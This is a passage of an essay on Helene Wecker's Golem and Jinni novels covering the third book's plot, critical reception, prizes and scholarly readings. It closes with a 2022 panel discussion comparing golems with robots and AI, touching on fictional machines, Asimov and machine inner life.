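Wecker sets the last novel, published in September 2026, in that year. Schaalman is out of the ground but still in his flask, and only Chava can release him. According to the publisher's summary in LitStack, he possesses one victim after another as the flask changes hands, first a French soldier travelling to New York and then a small-time mobster. Possession lets him control people much as a master controls a golem. He blames Chava for his banishment, as Blumberg-Kason notes, and once free he intends to be master of both her and Ahmad again.

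Ahmad has lost his job in Chicago after the crash of 1929 and is returning to New York. Before that he goes up in an airplane for the first time, a big event for a jinni who can no longer fly by himself. Thomas Beshara, a riveter on the unfinished Empire State Building, has hidden ties to both him and Chava. Wecker told Book Notions that she watched a lot of archival footage of the men who walked its girders without a safety line.

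Kreindel, now in her early thirties, comes back into the story reluctantly, and the publisher hints that she may be crucial to saving Chava. She is well placed to help because she helped to make a golem and knows the bond from the master's side, which Chava never has. She has also lost a golem, which may explain her reluctance. Kirkus Reviews, as quoted by LitStack, reports that the story ends happily ever after, "which, for the two principals, means eternity", although Blumberg-Kason gives Ahmad only another six hundred years.

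## How reviewers and scholars read the novel, and how it entered talk about AI

Reviewers mostly liked *The Hidden Palace* when it came out in 2021, and Kreindel was their favorite new character. Kirkus Reviews gave the novel a starred review, in which the reviewer described her as its most resourceful character. Starkston, writing for Historical Novels Review, found her "convincingly childlike but intelligent", with deep wounds under a tough exterior. Tadiana and Jana, reviewing for Fantasy Literature, both loved her, though Tadiana noted that she is stubborn and doesn't always choose wisely. These reviewers said less about her as a golem's master, and none asked whether a child should be giving him orders. Starkston calls the golem in the basement lethal, but treats him as a touch of magical realism in a moving portrait of a girl.

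The historical setting drew as much praise. Robert Nagler Miller (2022), in *Hadassah Magazine*, thought the book strongest on dislocation. Its Jewish and Syrian Christian immigrants have to decide whether to keep their religious traditions, which language to speak and how much of themselves to give up to fit in. Miller suggested that the golem and the jinni may stand for many of our ancestors. Jana argued that without the *Titanic* and the labour disputes the story would have felt hollow and cut off from the real world. BookPage's reviewer called the eight years between the books "a minor eternity", which suited such long-lived characters, and judged the sequel worth the wait. The Harper Library Book Club reprints the passage.

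Chava's teaching was the other favourite, at least at Fantasy Literature, where Tadiana and Marion Deeds both singled it out.

### Complaints about pace, Yossele and Dima

Several reviewers compared *The Hidden Palace* to serial fiction. Publishers Weekly described the first novel as a "propulsive battle of good versus evil" and the second as closer to Dickens. Matthue Roth made the same comparison for the Jewish Book Council, in a passage Wecker reprinted on her website's blog, *News & Updates*. He recalled the instalments that kept Dickens's readers in a frenzy for the next chapter, and he admired the "grand but slow-moving master plan" behind Wecker's story.

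Tadiana liked the book but felt the slowness more. She thought it meandered between subplots, as the first novel had, and that the final scenes weren't quite as powerful as the earlier ones. She found two of the endings anticlimactic, those of Toby's nightmares and Dima's search for a kindred spirit. Jana agreed and wanted some trimming. The plot probably explains much of this. In the first novel, the main characters share an enemy in Schaalman, but in the second Wecker has to bring half a dozen lives together without him.

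Reviewers disagreed about how complete the story is. Kirkus's reviewer called it self-contained but promised more to come. Jana thought this description fit the first novel better, because the second left her with many more unanswered questions. Wecker has since taken up some of them in the third novel.

Jana was also disappointed that Yossele mattered so little to the story. He gets little space in the reviews too. Publishers Weekly mentions him only as "another golem", in a list of things that drive the plot, and Kirkus's reviewer covers him in half a sentence. Short reviews leave out a lot, but it is striking that these mention a creature built to kill only briefly.

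Dima divided the three Fantasy Literature reviewers. For Jana, she "never jumped off the page". Deeds had the same trouble at first, but came to see Dima as a temptation to Ahmad and as a measure of how he has changed without noticing. This reading explains why the novel needs Dima, but it doesn't quite answer Jana's complaint that Dima didn't seem alive, since a character can serve both purposes and still be thin.

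Deeds may also be giving Ahmad too little credit. While building his palace, Ahmad wonders whether Dima is right about him and whether he has "strayed too far from his nature". So he does see the change, but he fears it is a perversion.

### Which book won which prize

*The Hidden Palace* won the 2021 National Jewish Book Award in the Book Club category and the 2021 Golden Poppy Award for science fiction and fantasy, which California's independent booksellers give to writers who live in the state. Jewish LearningWorks chose it for One Bay One Book, a year of shared reading and events around the San Francisco Bay Area, and Polygon listed it among the best science fiction and fantasy of 2021.

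*The Golem and the Jinni* won the other two awards on the list, the Mythopoeic Award for Adult Literature and the VCU Cabell First Novelist Award, as well as Hadassah Magazine's Harold U. Ribalow Prize. The first novel was also nominated for the Nebula, World Fantasy and James Tiptree, Jr. awards, according to Political Theology Network's *The Golem and the Jinni, Helene Wecker (2013)*. According to the same page, the novel never reached a bestseller list, but this is doubtful because Book Notions introduces Wecker as a New York Times bestselling author.

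The first novel did better with fantasy juries than The Hidden Palace did. The sequel's category at the Jewish awards suits it, because the book gives reading groups plenty to argue about.

### Four scholars on work, exile, love and time

The Political Theology Network page introduces a symposium of four essays. Political theology studies how religious ideas shape political ones, and the contributors wanted to see what a fantasy novel could add to the field. They write mainly about the first book, so their arguments need some testing against The Hidden Palace.

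Marika Rose writes about work, and asks what Chava's and Ahmad's choices, within the limits of their natures, reveal about the American dream of freedom. The symposium's introduction points out that both earn acceptance by being useful, and that their work divides along the usual gender lines. Chava does repetitive domestic labour to an inhumanly high standard, while Ahmad can't bear repetition and makes art. This pattern is less clear in the sequel, where Chava leaves the bakery for college and a profession, though she teaches cooking, and Ahmad shuts himself away to make something that no customer has ordered and nobody is supposed to see. *On the Shoulders of Giants*, an essay in the Macksey Journal, also discusses gender in the first novel, and treats Chava as a subversion of the female golem myth.

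In *Fantasy and the Prophetic*, Fatima Tofighi argues that imagination lets the two characters overcome their bonds. She draws on Abu Nasr al-Farabi, a Muslim philosopher who died in 950 and who held that the imagination stores what the senses take in and can recombine it. In a prophet, he thought, it also receives truths directly from a higher intellect and turns them into images. Al-Farabi wanted the person with the strongest imagination to govern the city. Tofighi sees the danger in giving power to a self-proclaimed prophet, so she proposes a prophetic community, bound by a democratic vote, whose members can picture a better world. She argues that exiles are good at this because they already carry another place in their heads. Her example is the tin ceiling on which Ahmad recreates his lost desert palace.

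In *The Hidden Palace* the Jinni tries again on a much larger scale, and his imagination cuts him off from everyone. Alana Vincent's *The Political Romance of Clay and Air* draws on the sequel more than the other contributions do, and the palace is central to its argument. Vincent argues against the political philosopher Hannah Arendt, who thought of love as a private feeling and a danger to politics. Arendt separated private and public life so sharply that she regarded laws against interracial marriage as a graver wrong than segregated schools. Vincent thinks that love across a cultural divide is already political, because the lovers build a shared world by putting into words what people from one community would never need to say.

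Vincent's best evidence is a conversation in the first novel. Chava tells Ahmad that she heard her master's every thought and obeyed without hesitation. "That's terrible," he says. When he asks if she was happy, she answers that happy isn't the word, but that "It felt right." Ahmad thinks he understands because he has been a captive too. Vincent argues that his own experience misleads him, because living under another's will violated his nature but fitted Chava's.

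Ahmad is the one person whose desires Chava can't sense, so Vincent is less convincing when she writes that Chava has to restrain herself from meeting his desires before he voices them. Chava might still try to guess them, but she is better placed to treat him as an equal than Vincent allows.

In the sequel, Dima should be an easier choice for Ahmad because he wouldn't have to explain himself to her, but he finds that he can't connect with her. Alone in the Amherst, he feels that something is missing from his palace and that Chava would know what it was. He learns what it is at the climax, when other people get in and the structure collapses. "I never accounted for the weight of others, of people," he thinks. Vincent takes this as proof that an entirely private world is no world at all. Wecker decided how much the palace could bear, so the collapse doesn't prove that claim, but it does show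 that she had come to much the same view.

Zhange Ni's *Intimate Association Beyond Secular Time* starts from the philosopher Charles Taylor's distinction between the "porous" selves of people in premodern societies, which were open to spirits and forces around them, and the "buffered" selves of modern people, which have a firm boundary between inside and outside. Chava, who feels the wants of everyone nearby, has an extremely porous self. Ni also sees her and Ahmad as rebels against modern time, the uniform time of railways and markets, because they outlive human generations and spend their sleepless nights walking and thinking instead of producing or consuming.

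Ni objects to Schaalman being evil, since he too escapes ordinary time, by being reborn over and over. Western stories usually condemn people who seek immortality, whereas Daoist tales honour some of them. Ni argues that because Wecker keeps the wicked magician, the first novel turns into a fight between good and bad magic and leaves the modern world unchallenged.

*The Hidden Palace* partly meets this objection. Its new maker of golems, Lev Altschul, is reckless, but he wants to save lives and has no interest in living forever. The third novel then brings Schaalman back, which somewhat supports Ni.

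### How AI came into it

None of this criticism is about artificial intelligence. Kirkus's reviewer, Publishers Weekly, Starkston, Miller and the Fantasy Literature trio don't mention it. Among the scholars, Ni comes closest, by citing an essay on golems and biotechnology. Jewish LearningWorks' *Helene Wecker*, a guide to coverage of the book, includes a Wired article by Adam Rogers, but its headline is about building imaginary worlds from real parts. This had changed little by 2026. Blumberg-Kason reviewed the third novel without mentioning AI. Wecker told Book Notions that she wanted readers to sense how hard immigrant life was, and in The Times of Israel's *Golem and Jinni bid bittersweet goodbye in final book of gripping fantasy* (2026) she said the last book was about legacy.

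AI became part of the discussion of the novel when someone asked Wecker about it in public. In late 2022, she discussed whether robots and golems could be religious with Schwartz and Shulevitz at the New York Jewish Book Festival. Moment magazine printed a condensed version of the conversation in its July 2023 issue on AI. ChatGPT was new when they spoke, and Shulevitz had asked it for a college-level essay on the tragedy of the commons, the way individuals can ruin a resource they share. A political scientist she knew thought the result would make a good ninth-grade essay.

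People had connected golems with computers long before Wecker. Shulevitz read out part of a speech that Gershom Scholem, the historian of Jewish mysticism, gave in 1965 to welcome a new computer at the Weizmann Institute in Israel. Scholem called it a modern golem that needed only zero and one, whereas the old kind depended on the 22 letters of the Hebrew alphabet. Wecker's novels gave the panel a new example of this comparison, but there is no sign that they have influenced how engineers or policymakers think about AI.

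Schwartz opened by asking what people have that golems and robots lack. Wecker had no ready answer, but she did distinguish golems from robots. A golem exists to protect, she said, and nobody can buy or sell one as they would a robot. Then she remembered that Rotfeld had paid for Chava, and revised her answer. After the sale, she said, Chava was *his* golem, and there was a connection between them. "I am just now deciding", she said, that the difference is "the connection to the master, to the community."

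This was a tentative idea, and other examples from the same conversation don't fit it well. Schwartz described the cyborg in Marge Piercy's novel *He, She and It*, which was built to defend a community and dies doing so. Klara, the robot in Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, comes from a shop and is devoted to one girl. Both have the tie that is supposed to distinguish a golem. In Wecker's own books the tie can also pass to someone else, as it does when Kreindel inherits Yossele. Still, the distinction is partly right about Wecker's golems. A golem's bond is to a particular person, and its behaviour depends on who that person is, whereas a shop-bought machine should work the same way for any customer.

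Schwartz also brought up Isaac Asimov's *I, Robot*, in which robots must never harm a human being or let one come to harm. The robots end up secretly running the world because they conclude that people are safest without free will. They do this while still obeying their rules, whereas in most golem stories the danger begins when the creature stops obeying.

Shulevitz distinguished more firmly between fictional and real machines. She said that fictional robots and golems "absolutely do" have subjectivity, or an inner life, but that real robots have none "that we are aware of." In her view, people attribute it to them because they want their creations to have free will. Wecker made a similar point about her characters in a 2023 post marking ten years of *The Golem and the Jinni*, writing that her children arrived with free will of their own, while the people she invents can do nothing without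 her say-so. Chava certainly has an inner life, because Wecker gave her one. Nobody can settle the question that way for a real machine, and Shulevitz warned against inferring an inner life just because a machine can copy everything people do. Her warning did not depend on chatbots writing badly, so it still applies even though they have improved enormously since that ninth-grade essay.

Near the end, Schwartz wondered whether a robot that argued back would show some sign of a self. Shulevitz replied that one could always ask if someone had programmed it to argue. Wecker, who spoke of training rather than programming, asked what such machines had been trained on and "At what point does being trained so well equal free will?" She also asked how anyone would know when a machine had reached that point.

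The change matters because a programmer can point to a rule they wrote, but when training shapes behaviour through examples, nobody may be able to say exactly where a given response came from. That makes it harder to dismiss a machine's arguments as someone else's instructions, though it doesn't show that the machine is free. Shulevitz didn't try to answer the question, which she said philosophy would be working on for the next 50 years.
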